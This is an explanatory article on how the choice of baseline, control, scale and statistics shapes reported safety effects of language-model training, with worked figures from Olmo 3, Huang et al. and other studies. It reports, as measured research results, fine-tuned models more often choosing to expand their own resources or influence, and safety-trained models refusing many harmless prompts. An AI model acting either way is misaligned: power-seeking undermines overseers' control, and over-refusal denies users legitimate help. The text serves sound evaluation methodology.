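# Choosing the baseline when reporting how training changes a model's safety

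## What a baseline is and how it turns a score into an effect

The same trained language model can count as safer or less safe depending on which model researchers compare it with. In the usual safety test, researchers send a model a fixed list of unsafe requests, and a second model, the judge, marks each response as harmful or harmless. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses marked harmful, so lower is safer. This rate means little on its own. Miller (2024) says in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that model test scores in general make sense mainly in comparison with other models' scores. To report the effect of training, researchers therefore need a second number. The reference baseline is the model, score or rate that supplies it.

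In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve saved versions of Olmo 3, an openly documented model with 7 billion parameters. One benchmark, AILuminate, contained 1,200 hazardous prompts. The harmfulness rate was 35.4% for the version that had only learned to predict text, 4.8% after a first round of training as an assistant, and 9.8% at the end of training. With the first version as the baseline, the finished assistant is 25.6 percentage points safer, but with the second as the baseline, it is 5.0 points less safe and gives harmful answers about twice as often. Both differences are calculated from the published rates.

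### The stages of training

Olmo 3 offers so many candidate baselines because developers train a language model in stages and save copies of its weights, called checkpoints, along the way. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, which produces a pretrained model. Midtraining continues on a smaller, more selective set of documents. The term has no settled meaning; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised data than pretraining and more data than post-training. Team Olmo's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for midtraining and, for the 7-billion-parameter model, another 50 billion to adapt it to long documents.

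Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant, an instruction-tuned model. Its two main methods, according to *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025), are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning it produces answers of its own, and the training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Olmo 3 has a step between the two, direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. It also splits into two branches: Instruct models answer at once, and Think models first write out their reasoning. Latif and colleagues measured these harmfulness rates on AILuminate and on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests:

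| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Papers often call the baseline the "base model", but the term is ambiguous. Latif and colleagues use "base" for the pretrained Olmo 3 and also for an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-3B. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its two base models as instruction-tuned but links to Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which are the names of the pretrained versions. A pretrained model has had little or no training in refusal, so the meaning of a safety loss depends heavily on which kind of model was the baseline.

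### Possible baselines

The most common choice is the starting checkpoint, the saved model from which a given training step begins, whatever training it has already had. For reinforcement learning in Olmo 3, that is the checkpoint after preference optimisation, which the table above leaves out. Preference optimisation raised the harmfulness rate in both branches, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. The Instruct model therefore ended safer than its starting checkpoint but a little less safe than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. Only the comparison with the starting checkpoint isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because the other also includes the effect of preference optimisation.

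An earlier stage is also the natural baseline when training is meant to repair a model's safety. Latif and colleagues gave safety training to VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model descended from Qwen2.5-3B, and its harmfulness rate fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. Qwen2.5-3B itself scored 10.5%, so most of the drop was a return to the earlier model's level. A reader who sees only the first two numbers may mistake that recovery for new safety.

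A matched control is a separate model that researchers train for the comparison. They give a second copy of the starting checkpoint the same training as the treated model, except for the ingredient under test. A matched-compute control uses the same amount of training computation as the treated model, which usually means training the same architecture on the same number of tokens. In studies of harmful training data, a benign control is trained on the same prompts with harmless answers.

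Two other baselines come from outside the experiment. One is another developer's system. In the audit by Latif and colleagues, three commercial models had harmfulness rates of 2.5% to 4.3% on AILuminate. Comparing them helps someone choose a model but shows almost nothing about the effect of any one training step, because the models differ in size, data and methods. The other baseline is chance level, the score expected from random guessing, such as 25% on four-option questions. It is useful for measuring how much of an ability survives.

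### Treated, control and start

With a starting checkpoint, a matched control and a treated model all scored on the same test, the total change splits in two:

treated − start = (treated − control) + (control − start)

The first bracket is the effect of the ingredient being tested. The second is the effect of training the model further on whatever data the control received. Comparing the trained model only with the starting checkpoint gives the sum of these effects, so readers can't tell how large each one is.

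Kaplan (2026) provides all three numbers in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan fine-tuned the model Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers. The control was the same model fine-tuned with the same settings on correct answers to the same questions. Kaplan counted how often the model refused harmful requests and, in a second test, how often it declined to expand its own resources, access or influence beyond what its task needed. Kaplan ran the second test with the model's step-by-step reasoning on and again with it off. The last three columns are calculated from Kaplan's rates, in percentage points.

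| Test | Start | Control | Treated | Treated − start | Treated − control | Control − start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests, reasoning on | 87.1% | 78.6% | 62.3% | −24.8 | −16.3 | −8.5 |
| Declines self-interested options, reasoning on | 95.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% | −11.1 | −12.1 | +1.0 |
| Declines self-interested options, reasoning off | 82.8% | 87.8% | 44.8% | −38.0 | −43.0 | +5.0 |

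On refusals, about a third of the drop from the starting checkpoint also appears in the control, which was trained on no harmful data. On self-interest, the control scored 5 points higher than the starting checkpoint, so measuring from the starting checkpoint makes the harmful data look slightly milder than measuring from the control does. Both of these differences between the control and the starting checkpoint are uncertain. The refusal test had only 35 questions, and Kaplan considers the control's 8.5-point drop within the noise. The 5-point gain disappears when Kaplan excludes replies that take no position. With reasoning off, though, the control's refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 points lower than the starting checkpoint's, and Kaplan gives such losses as the reason for measuring from the control.

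How much of a safety loss a researcher attributes to the training data depends on the control. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the questions in two ordinary instruction datasets, and the model stayed far less harmful than after fine-tuning on the human-written answers. This suggests that the loss comes more from new content or format than from updating the weights. A researcher who used the model trained on its own answers as the control would attribute most of the damage to the human-written answers, while one who used the unmodified model could not separate the effect of those answers from the effect of updating the weights. Controls can also be mismatched by accident. Fraser and colleagues note that training on two datasets of different sizes for the same number of passes gives the models different numbers of training steps.

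Medical statisticians have long faced the same choice. *Statistical analysis of two arm randomized pre-post designs with one post-treatment measurement* describes two ways to measure a treatment's effect, as the difference between the groups' final scores or as the difference between their changes from the start. In a randomised trial, the two measures agree on average because randomisation gives both groups the same expected starting score. For language models, they agree exactly whenever the treated and control models are trained from the same checkpoint, because subtracting the same starting score from both final scores doesn't change the difference between them.

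It is a mistake to test each group against its own baseline and then compare which changes are significant. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, describe a trial of an "anti-ageing" cream in which wrinkles improved significantly from baseline with the cream (P = 0.013) but not with the placebo (P = 0.11). The trial's investigators treated this as evidence for the cream, although the direct comparison between cream and placebo was not significant. Bland and Altman also simulated 10,000 trials of two equally effective treatments, and in 37.1% of them exactly one group changed significantly. If each test has probability P of detecting the common change, the chance that exactly one test detects it is 2P(1 − P), which reaches 50% at P = 0.5.

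Latif and colleagues handled results like these correctly. They trained VibeThinker-3B for safety in two ways that differed only in whether a penalty pulled the weights back towards their starting values. Without the penalty, harmfulness fell by 1.7 points, with a 95% interval that included zero. With it, harmfulness fell by 5.5 points, and the interval excluded zero. They showed that the penalty helped by comparing the two methods directly, since the separate intervals could not establish this. Harmfulness fell by 3.81 points more with the penalty, with an interval from 1.63 to 6.13.

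### When the test changes along with the model

The identity assumes that all three models took the same test. If the researchers prompt or judge one of them differently, any resulting change in its score enters one of the brackets and looks like an effect of training. Latif and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in a single Qwen3 checkpoint with 1.7 billion parameters, and its harmfulness rate on AILuminate and SORRY-Bench prompts went from 31.7% to 40.8% without any training. The direction of the shift isn't predictable either, since reasoning made answers better aligned in Kaplan's experiments. The opening example has a mild form of this problem. The pretrained Olmo 3 received its requests as raw text to continue, while the later checkpoints received them in a chat format, so some unknown part of the 25.6 points may be due to the format.

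Missing answers can also distort a score. VibeThinker-3B often ran out of room before finishing its reasoning, and gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate prompts. Of those answers, 18.3% were harmful. Counting the missing answers as safe lowers the harmful rate to 11.7% without making the model any safer.

Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel in a comparison as long as they are the same before and after training. This is true of a constant offset but not of all errors. Suppose a judge flags a share h of truly harmful answers and a share f of harmless ones. The measured rate is then f + (h − f) × the true rate. Subtracting two measured rates removes f but leaves the true difference multiplied by (h − f). In one of Kaplan's checks, the judge flagged 77% of known harmful medical answers and none of the correct ones, so a true difference of 10 points would be measured as 7.7.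 If training also changes the style of the answers in a way that alters h, this scaling no longer holds.

### Scales for stating a change

After choosing a baseline, researchers still have to choose a scale. Here, b is the baseline's score and t is the trained model's score, both as fractions between 0 and 1.

The simplest measure is the difference t − b, in percentage points. The relative change is (t − b)/b, and for a falling harmfulness rate the relative reduction is (b − t)/b. Headroom is the distance from the baseline's score to the end of the scale it can still move towards. The share of headroom is the part of that distance the model has covered, which is (t − b)/(1 − b) for a score that rises. For a score that falls towards zero, it equals the relative reduction, (b − t)/b. Researchers use the share of headroom to compare models that start at different levels. The log-odds of a rate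 p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so the change in log-odds is ln[t/(1 − t)] − ln[b/(1 − b)]. This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where a small change in points can mean a large proportional change.

In an invented example, safety training lowers model A's harmfulness rate from 4% to 2% and model B's from 50% to 40%.

| Scale | Model A, 4% to 2% | Model B, 50% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
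| Fall in percentage points | 2 | 10 |
| Relative reduction | 50% | 20% |
| Share of headroom | 50% | 20% |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.71 | 0.41 |

B improved five times as much as A in points, but A improved more on every other scale. If the researcher counts harmless responses instead, A goes from 96% to 98%, a relative increase of 2.1%, and B goes from 50% to 60%, a relative increase of 20%, so B now has the larger relative change. Relative change depends on which of the two complementary outcomes is counted, while the sizes of the other three measures stay the same, provided headroom is measured towards the safe end both times.

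I think the right scale depends on the question. Percentage points are useful for estimating how many harmful answers will reach users from a given number of unsafe requests. The relative reduction measures how much of the remaining problem a method removes. Log-odds suit comparisons between models with very different starting rates, but they are hard to picture and have no finite value at 0% or 100%.

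A drop on a test of ability can also be reported as a share of the above-chance score. If the chance level is c and a model's score falls from b to t, that share is (b − t)/(b − c). For example, if accuracy on four-option questions, where chance is 25%, drops from 65% to 45%, the model has lost 20 points, which is 31% of its original score but half of its above-chance score. The choice of scale can make a safety tax, the loss of general ability attributed to safety training, look modest or severe.

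A reversal like the one between A and B occurs in obesity treatment. *Analysis of data with dependent measures in clinical and experimental studies* points out that heavier patients lose more weight but a smaller percentage of their body weight. Percentage change can also make a real effect harder to detect, as Vickers (2001) found in *The use of percentage change from baseline as an outcome*, using a simulated pain trial with 100 patients. When the correlation between first and last scores was weak (0.2), percentage change detected the effect 45.1% of the time, the plain change 50.7%, the final score alone 70.5%, and a regression that adjusts the final score for the first 72.3%. Percentage change had the lowest power at most of the correlations tested and never beat the plain change. Vickers recommends testing for an effect on another scale, then using mean baseline scores to convert the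 result to a percentage.

The warning applies only partly here. Vickers computed a percentage for each patient, whereas a relative reduction in harmfulness usually comes from two overall rates, which is close to the recommended conversion. The problem returns when someone averages relative reductions over several benchmarks or models, because they are then dividing by small, noisy baselines. Model A's baseline rate of 4% is 8 harmful responses on 200 prompts. If the baseline had happened to produce 6 or 10 harmful responses, and the trained model still produced 4, the relative reduction would have been 33% or 60% instead of 50%.

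### Floors and ceilings

A harmfulness rate cannot go below 0% and a refusal rate cannot exceed 100%. Near these limits, floor and ceiling effects compress differences between models. They also leave more room for change in one direction than the other. After supervised fine-tuning, the Instruct version of Olmo 3 scores 3.0% on SORRY-Bench, so further training can improve that score by at most 3 points but worsen it by up to 97. On a four-option test, the practical floor is chance level (25%), so a model scoring 30% can lose only about 5 points of measurable ability.

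A finer scale does not necessarily help. Kaplan had a second judge grade replies from 1 to 7, and with reasoning on, 97% of the control's replies already scored 7.

Kaplan's data also allow a rough estimate of how much a ceiling can shrink a measured drop. With reasoning off, a model fine-tuned on a mixture in which three quarters of the medical answers were harmful scored 30.4 points below the control on self-interest (57.4% against 87.8%). With reasoning on, it scored only 1.2 points below (95.4% against 96.6%). The first drop is 1.68 in log-odds, and the same shift from 96.6% would give 84.2%, a drop of 12.4 points. (This calculation is not Kaplan's, and it assumes that, apart from the ceiling, the shift in log-odds would be the same with reasoning on and off.) The ceiling could therefore explain a reduction from 30 points to 12, but not the further reduction to about 1, which agrees with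 Kaplan's view that compression accounts for only part of the result.

The best models' scores on a benchmark often bunch together, which is called saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation.

### How sure a difference is

Model A's fall from 4% to 2% means that harmful responses dropped from 8 out of 200 to 4. In the most favorable case, the remaining four were among the original eight, so the results changed on only four prompts and all four improved. By chance alone, four changes would all go in the same direction, whether better or worse, one time in eight. Model B went from 100 harmful responses to 80. In the same favorable case, its 20 changes would all go in the same direction by chance about twice in a million.

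This way of counting is a paired comparison. It looks at each question and asks how the two models differ on it, which removes much of the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. In Miller's formula, the standard error of the difference is the square root of

SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. With equal standard errors and r = 0.5, pairing halves the variance at no cost. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, works through HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. Two models that each solve about half of them must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, by 8 with it, and by only 2 to 4 if the researchers also average several answers per question.

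The unit to resample is the question. Kaplan computes intervals for self-interest by drawing whole questions at random, with replacement, 10,000 times, keeping all versions of a question and both models' answers to it together. Each question appeared in six wordings, and treating those as independent would have understated the variance of a comparison by up to a factor of three. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends the paired method to any number of models, so that it can compare the start, control and treated models together, and adjusts for the extra comparisons. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

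All of this concerns two particular sets of weights, but a claim about a training method also has to allow for random variation between training runs. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. After four passes, one run had a harmfulness rate of 0.73 and another had 0.82. The prompts were identical, so the nine-point difference came from training and from randomness in the answers. Only more runs, not more prompts, would remove the part due to training. Runs are expensive, which is presumably why Latif and colleagues had one per method in their safety training. The spread is not always this wide. When Kaplan repeated three fine-tunes with a second seed, the results agreed within the intervals.

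Repeated runs also cannot replace resampling the questions. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and give the same answers every time. Their scores don't vary between runs, but another 100 questions from the same source could easily reverse their order.

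## Safety training of reasoning models, measured against two earlier stages

A reasoning model usually begins as an instruction-tuned model. Developers train it on problems with long worked solutions, or reward correct answers, until it writes out its reasoning before it answers. This raises its scores on hard problems but often makes it more willing to help with unsafe requests, so some developers add safety training at the end. Researchers can then compare the finished model with the reasoning model from just before the safety training, or with the original instruction-tuned model. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for all three stages, and for one of its models, safety improved relative to one earlier stage but worsened relative to the other.

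### The experiment and its two baselines

Huang and colleagues started from s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that another team had built from Qwen-32B-instruct. (Huang and colleagues call Qwen-32B-instruct the "base model", although it is instruction-tuned.) They fine-tuned two copies of s1.1-32B with the same settings, each for five passes through a different dataset of 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. In SafeChain, which another team had distilled from a larger DeepSeek reasoning model, a long passage of reasoning about the request comes before each refusal. In DirectRefusal, which Huang and colleagues put together themselves, the reasoning is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!"

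They measured accuracy on AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (PhD-level multiple-choice science questions) and MATH500 (a broader set of mathematics problems). To measure harmfulness, they sent each model 1,000 unsafe prompts from the BeaverTails collection and scored the responses with BeaverTails' own moderation model. All scores are percentages.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmfulness rate |
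|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B (reasoning model) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |

Huang and colleagues use the reasoning model as the baseline for both datasets' effects and conclude that safety training restores safety but reduces reasoning ability. The next table shows the changes recalculated from both baselines, in percentage points.

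| Change | From the reasoning model | From the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| SafeChain, harmfulness | −29.6 | +14.1 |
| SafeChain, average accuracy | −7.1 | +15.6 |
| DirectRefusal, harmfulness | −59.6 | −15.9 |
| DirectRefusal, average accuracy | −30.9 | −8.3 |

The SafeChain model is much safer than the reasoning model but somewhat less accurate. It is much more accurate than Qwen-32B-instruct but gives almost twice as many harmful answers.

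Both comparisons are correct, but they suit different decisions. Someone deciding whether to give s1.1-32B safety training needs the first, which covers only that step. Someone deciding whether to replace Qwen-32B-instruct with the finished reasoning model needs the second, which covers the combined effects of reasoning training and safety training. SafeChain removed 68% of the harmfulness and 31% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added. DirectRefusal more than reversed both increases, leaving a model that was safer than Qwen-32B-instruct but worse on all three tests.

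DirectRefusal may also have had an advantage in the safety test, because its harmful requests come from a version of BeaverTails, the collection that supplied the test prompts. The test prompts were new to the model, but they probably resembled DirectRefusal's training examples more closely than SafeChain's.

### Two more reasoning models

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, two other reasoning models built from Qwen-32B-instruct. For these models, they report accuracy only on GPQA. Before safety training, the DeepSeek model's harmfulness rate was 50.7% and LIMO's was 29.5%. The changes below are in percentage points, recalculated from the published scores.

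| Model and safety data | Harmfulness, from reasoning model | GPQA, from reasoning model | Harmfulness, from Qwen-32B-instruct | GPQA, from Qwen-32B-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 + SafeChain | −29.6 | −7.1 | +14.1 | +11.1 |
| DeepSeek + SafeChain | −8.6 | −1.0 | +25.4 | +14.1 |
| LIMO + SafeChain | +1.0 | −8.1 | +13.8 | +1.0 |
| s1.1 + DirectRefusal | −59.6 | −23.2 | −15.9 | −5.1 |
| DeepSeek + DirectRefusal | −44.4 | −15.2 | −10.4 | 0.0 |
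| LIMO + DirectRefusal | −28.3 | −14.6 | −15.5 | −5.6 |

Training on SafeChain did not make LIMO any safer. LIMO gave harmful answers to 305 of the 1,000 prompts after the training and 295 before it, a difference well within the noise, and it lost 16 of the 98 GPQA questions it had been getting right. Training on DirectRefusal brought LIMO's harmfulness rate down to 1.2%, so a floor effect can't explain SafeChain's failure. "Trade-off" is a poor description of this result, because LIMO lost accuracy without becoming safer.

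SafeChain lowered DeepSeek's GPQA score by only two questions out of 198. Huang and colleagues suggest that the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain text, so its style was close to DeepSeek's own. DirectRefusal lowered DeepSeek's GPQA score by 15.2 points from the reasoning model's score, to exactly that of Qwen-32B-instruct. With that instruction-tuned model as the baseline, the result is a safety gain of 10.4 points with no loss on GPQA.

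### Averaging benchmarks or pooling questions

The headline drop of 7.1 points for SafeChain also depends on how Huang and colleagues combined their three benchmarks. They weighted them equally, although AIME24 has 30 questions, GPQA has 198 and MATH500 has 500. One AIME24 question therefore counts as much as almost 17 MATH500 questions.

SafeChain's loss on AIME24 was 10 points, which is three questions. Those three questions account for 3.3 of the 7.1 points, or nearly half of the reported tax. Pooling all 728 questions and giving each the same weight produces different costs:

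| Accuracy change, in points | Equal weight per benchmark | Equal weight per question |
|---|---|---|
| SafeChain, from reasoning model | −7.1 | −5.2 |
| DirectRefusal, from reasoning model | −30.9 | −36.8 |
| SafeChain, from Qwen-32B-instruct | +15.6 | +18.8 |
| DirectRefusal, from Qwen-32B-instruct | −8.3 | −12.8 |

These figures are recalculated from the published percentages, which convert to whole numbers of correct answers. Pooling makes SafeChain's accuracy loss look smaller and DirectRefusal's look larger, because 69% of the questions come from MATH500, where SafeChain lost only 4.2 points and DirectRefusal lost 42.8.

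Pooling gives the smaller estimate of how much SafeChain lowers benchmark scores, and also the more precise one. A rough calculation that ignores pairing puts the standard error at about 2.0 points with pooling and 4.5 points with equal weights. However, equal weights treat the three benchmarks as equally important abilities, while pooling gives the most weight to the benchmark whose creators included the most questions. The safest course is to print the separate scores, as Huang and colleagues did, so that readers can apply their own weights.

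### The missing control

Even with the right baseline for the decision at hand, these results do not show that learning to refuse harmful requests damages reasoning. Fine-tuning for five passes over almost any 1,000 examples might lower the scores of a carefully tuned reasoning model. Huang and colleagues did not include a matched control, such as a third copy of s1.1-32B given the same amount of fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety.

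A good control for SafeChain would train on harmless questions, with reasoning and answers of similar length from the same DeepSeek model. If, hypothetically, that control lost 5 points, only about 2 points of SafeChain's 7.1-point loss would be due to the safety content. DirectRefusal would need a separate control with one fixed sentence of reasoning before ordinary answers, because training a model to skip its reasoning could lower its scores even if the training data had nothing to do with safety.

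The two safety datasets have the same number of examples and both teach refusal, yet the resulting models differ by 23.8 points in average accuracy. This weakly suggests that the form of the training text matters a great deal. The evidence is weak because the DirectRefusal model also refuses far more, so its larger drop in accuracy could come from stronger safety training.

### Safety content or unfamiliar text

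Several papers from 2026 test whether the loss comes from the form of the text by keeping the safety content roughly fixed and changing who writes it. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked mostly with s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B. They had the model rewrite the reasoning and refusals of an existing safety dataset in its own words, discarded versions that were too long or commented on the task, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the original text with the same settings.

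The safety training used the datasets DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. Before this training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% accuracy on four benchmarks. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

| Dataset | Accuracy after original text | Accuracy after rewritten text | Share of the loss that rewriting avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% |
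| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% |

Rewriting the training text changed safety little. With DirectRefusal, the average share of safe responses was 99.5% after training on the original text and 96.3% after training on the rewritten text, compared with 38.3% before any safety training. The results are good evidence that unfamiliar text causes much of the tax for DirectRefusal and R1-ACT. They don't show that safety content causes the rest, because the rewrites still followed reasoning the model hadn't produced and because further training may add to the tax whatever its content.

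In another test, Xie and colleagues fixed the number of examples at 600 and varied the share that the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with no rewritten examples to 66.4% with only rewritten ones. The exact size of this gain is uncertain because 600 unaltered examples gave 16.4% accuracy, not 29.0%, in a companion experiment on the amount of data, and Xie and colleagues do not explain the difference.

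Xie and colleagues also avoided any loss of average accuracy by using QLoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, on the rewritten DirectRefusal data. Average accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above the starting checkpoint, and 98.7% of responses were safe. However, five of the eight scores for the comparison model, which was trained the same way on the original text, are identical to those of the untouched s1.1-7B. Either the training barely changed the model or some of the values in its row are wrong.

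Part of the tax may come from refusals and unusable answers rather than a loss of reasoning ability. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B refused about half of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of excessive refusal. On mathematics problems, the trained models' answers had low overlap with the original models' answers, which Xie and colleagues also attribute to repeated safety phrases from the training data. A model that refuses a mathematics problem gets no credit, even if it could have solved it. The R1-ACT model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing among the usual ten options would give about 10%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

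Their results are an even starker example of the averaging problem. They include a second reference, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is the instruction-tuned model of the same size. Its average accuracy is 40.2%, so the model trained on rewritten DirectRefusal data beats it by 8.5 points and is also safer. But MMLU-Pro has 12,032 of the 14,049 questions, and the instruction-tuned model does much better on it (57.4% against 20.1%). Pooling the questions turns the 8.5-point lead into a deficit of about 29 points. Some of that deficit may come from the 5,000-token limit on reasoning and answer together, which penalises models that write at length. The deficit may also be understated, because the instruction-tuned model's 19.2% on MATH500 looks low and its accuracy may have been under-measured.

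#### How far the result carries over

The tax measured on s1.1-32B can vary considerably between experiments. Xie and colleagues also trained this model on DirectRefusal for five passes, and its harmfulness rate on BeaverTails fell from 59.5% to 0.5%, almost exactly as in Huang and colleagues' 2025 experiment. But the average accuracy loss on the three benchmarks that both studies used, weighted equally, was 16.5 points (recalculated from the published scores), compared with 30.9 in the earlier study. Most of the gap comes from MATH500, where the loss was 18.2 points instead of 42.8. The model, dataset and main training settings were the same, so a tax of 31 points cannot be a fixed property of DirectRefusal.

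The losses were smaller still when Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, used LoRA to train Qwen3 reasoning models on each dataset. Like QLoRA, LoRA trains only a small set of added weights. At 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, DirectRefusal lowered average accuracy by 4.3, 0.9 and 0.2 points, and SafeChain by 5.1, 3.9 and 0.5. SafeChain lowered accuracy more than DirectRefusal at all three sizes, the reverse of the result with s1.1-32B.

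These lower tax figures came with weaker safety gains. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, DirectRefusal reduced the 1.7-billion-parameter model's harmfulness rate only from 52.7% to 38.5%, while its refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 1.2% to 61.6%. SafeChain, which had also failed to help LIMO, made the 4-billion-parameter model considerably less safe on another set, StrongReject, raising its harmfulness rate from 8.3% to 41.2%. A tax figure is hard to interpret without the safety gain, because a method that barely changes the model will usually have a low tax.

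In Lee and colleagues' own method, each model writes all its training answers. For harmful requests, they add an instruction to refuse, keep the answers that a safety classifier accepts, and then train without the instruction. This lowered the two smaller models' scores by 1.0 and 0.5 points, and their harmfulness on HarmBench by 28 and 24 points. The result fits the idea that models lose less performance when they train on familiar text, and agrees with Fraser and colleagues' finding, in the opposite setting, that a model loses less safety when it trains on its own answers.

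Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that self-written text solves only part of the problem. Supervised fine-tuning still makes a model imitate a fixed answer, even when an earlier copy of the same model wrote it. On 500 harmful requests, they compared a model token by token with a copy that had a safety instruction. The two differed most in the first 10 tokens of the response, which in effect determine whether it complies, and much less after the first 30. Supervised fine-tuning gives every token equal weight, so much of the training goes into text that has little effect on compliance. Fu and colleagues instead let the model write new answers throughout training and correct it token by token towards the copy with the safety instruction. They report a better balance of safety and reasoning than with fixed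 self-written answers on all five models they tested.

None of these comparisons replaces a control without safety data, but another experiment suggests that such a control could lose accuracy. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on safety data, and its GPQA score stayed at 34.2%. When they mixed in 10,000 general-purpose examples to protect the model's abilities, the score fell to 23.6%. This isn't a clean test, because the mixture still contained safety data and involved about six times as many tokens. The same addition also lowered a Llama model's score by only 1.2 points. Still, ordinary data clearly can't be assumed harmless. Sun, Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the loss of ability after safety training to safety updates that disturb weights supporting other abilities. They list data selection, optimiser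 settings and benchmark sensitivity among the other possible causes.

### What counts as the tax

The worry that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones is older than reasoning models. Xie and colleagues trace the study of this "alignment tax" to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. In 2022, OpenAI mixed some pretraining-style learning into the reinforcement learning of InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model, to limit such losses. The natural baseline in that early work was a pretrained model or one close to it. By the time Huang and colleagues introduced the "safety tax" for reasoning models in 2025, the starting checkpoint had been through several more stages of training.

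Papers from 2026 do not agree on a starting model. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax as

max(accuracy before safety training − accuracy after safety training, 0)

where "before" means the reasoning model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues define it as the pretrained model's score minus the safety-trained model's score, with no floor at zero. Their experiments, however, measure changes from instruction-tuned models. The distinction matters because the step from a pretrained to an instruction-tuned model can raise scores, and those gains would cancel part of any later loss. The figures from Huang and colleagues show how far a change of baseline can move the result. SafeChain's tax is 7.1 points from the reasoning model and −15.6 points from the instruction-tuned model, or zero if the floor applies.

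A floor at zero can also make noise look like a tax if researchers apply it to each benchmark before averaging. In Lee and colleagues' test of DirectRefusal on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, two benchmark scores rose and two fell, for an average loss of 0.2 points. Counting the two gains as zero would triple the average loss to 0.6 points.

Sun, Liu and colleagues use a second definition during training that comes closer to a matched control. Their method trains on safety and reasoning data together. At each step, it compares the model's reasoning after the joint update with what its reasoning would have been after an update on the reasoning data alone. To a first approximation, the difference depends on whether the safety and reasoning updates push the weights in conflicting directions. When they do, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety update. Both updates in the comparison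 start from the same weights and use the same reasoning data, so the comparison excludes the general effects of further training on that data. However, the reasoning-only update does not replace the safety examples with an equal amount of other data.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) assumes a loss in its definition of the safety tax, the phenomenon that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". The near-zero losses on the larger Qwen3 models are hard to reconcile with "inevitably". Ulurmak and Kurban instead describe a family of trade-offs, in which different studies measure different things, and recommend measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming a loss.

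### Reporting every stage

When a training pipeline has several stages, researchers can avoid choosing one baseline by publishing the score at each stage, so that readers can compare any two. Latif and colleagues did this for harmfulness in Olmo 3, and the checkpoints they tested include five that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. On SORRY-Bench, reinforcement learning on instruction following lowered the pretrained model's harmfulness rate from 39.0% to 10.3%, while reinforcement learning on general tasks raised it to 55.7%. Because reinforcement learning can change harmfulness in either direction, researchers also have to state what each stage trained on.

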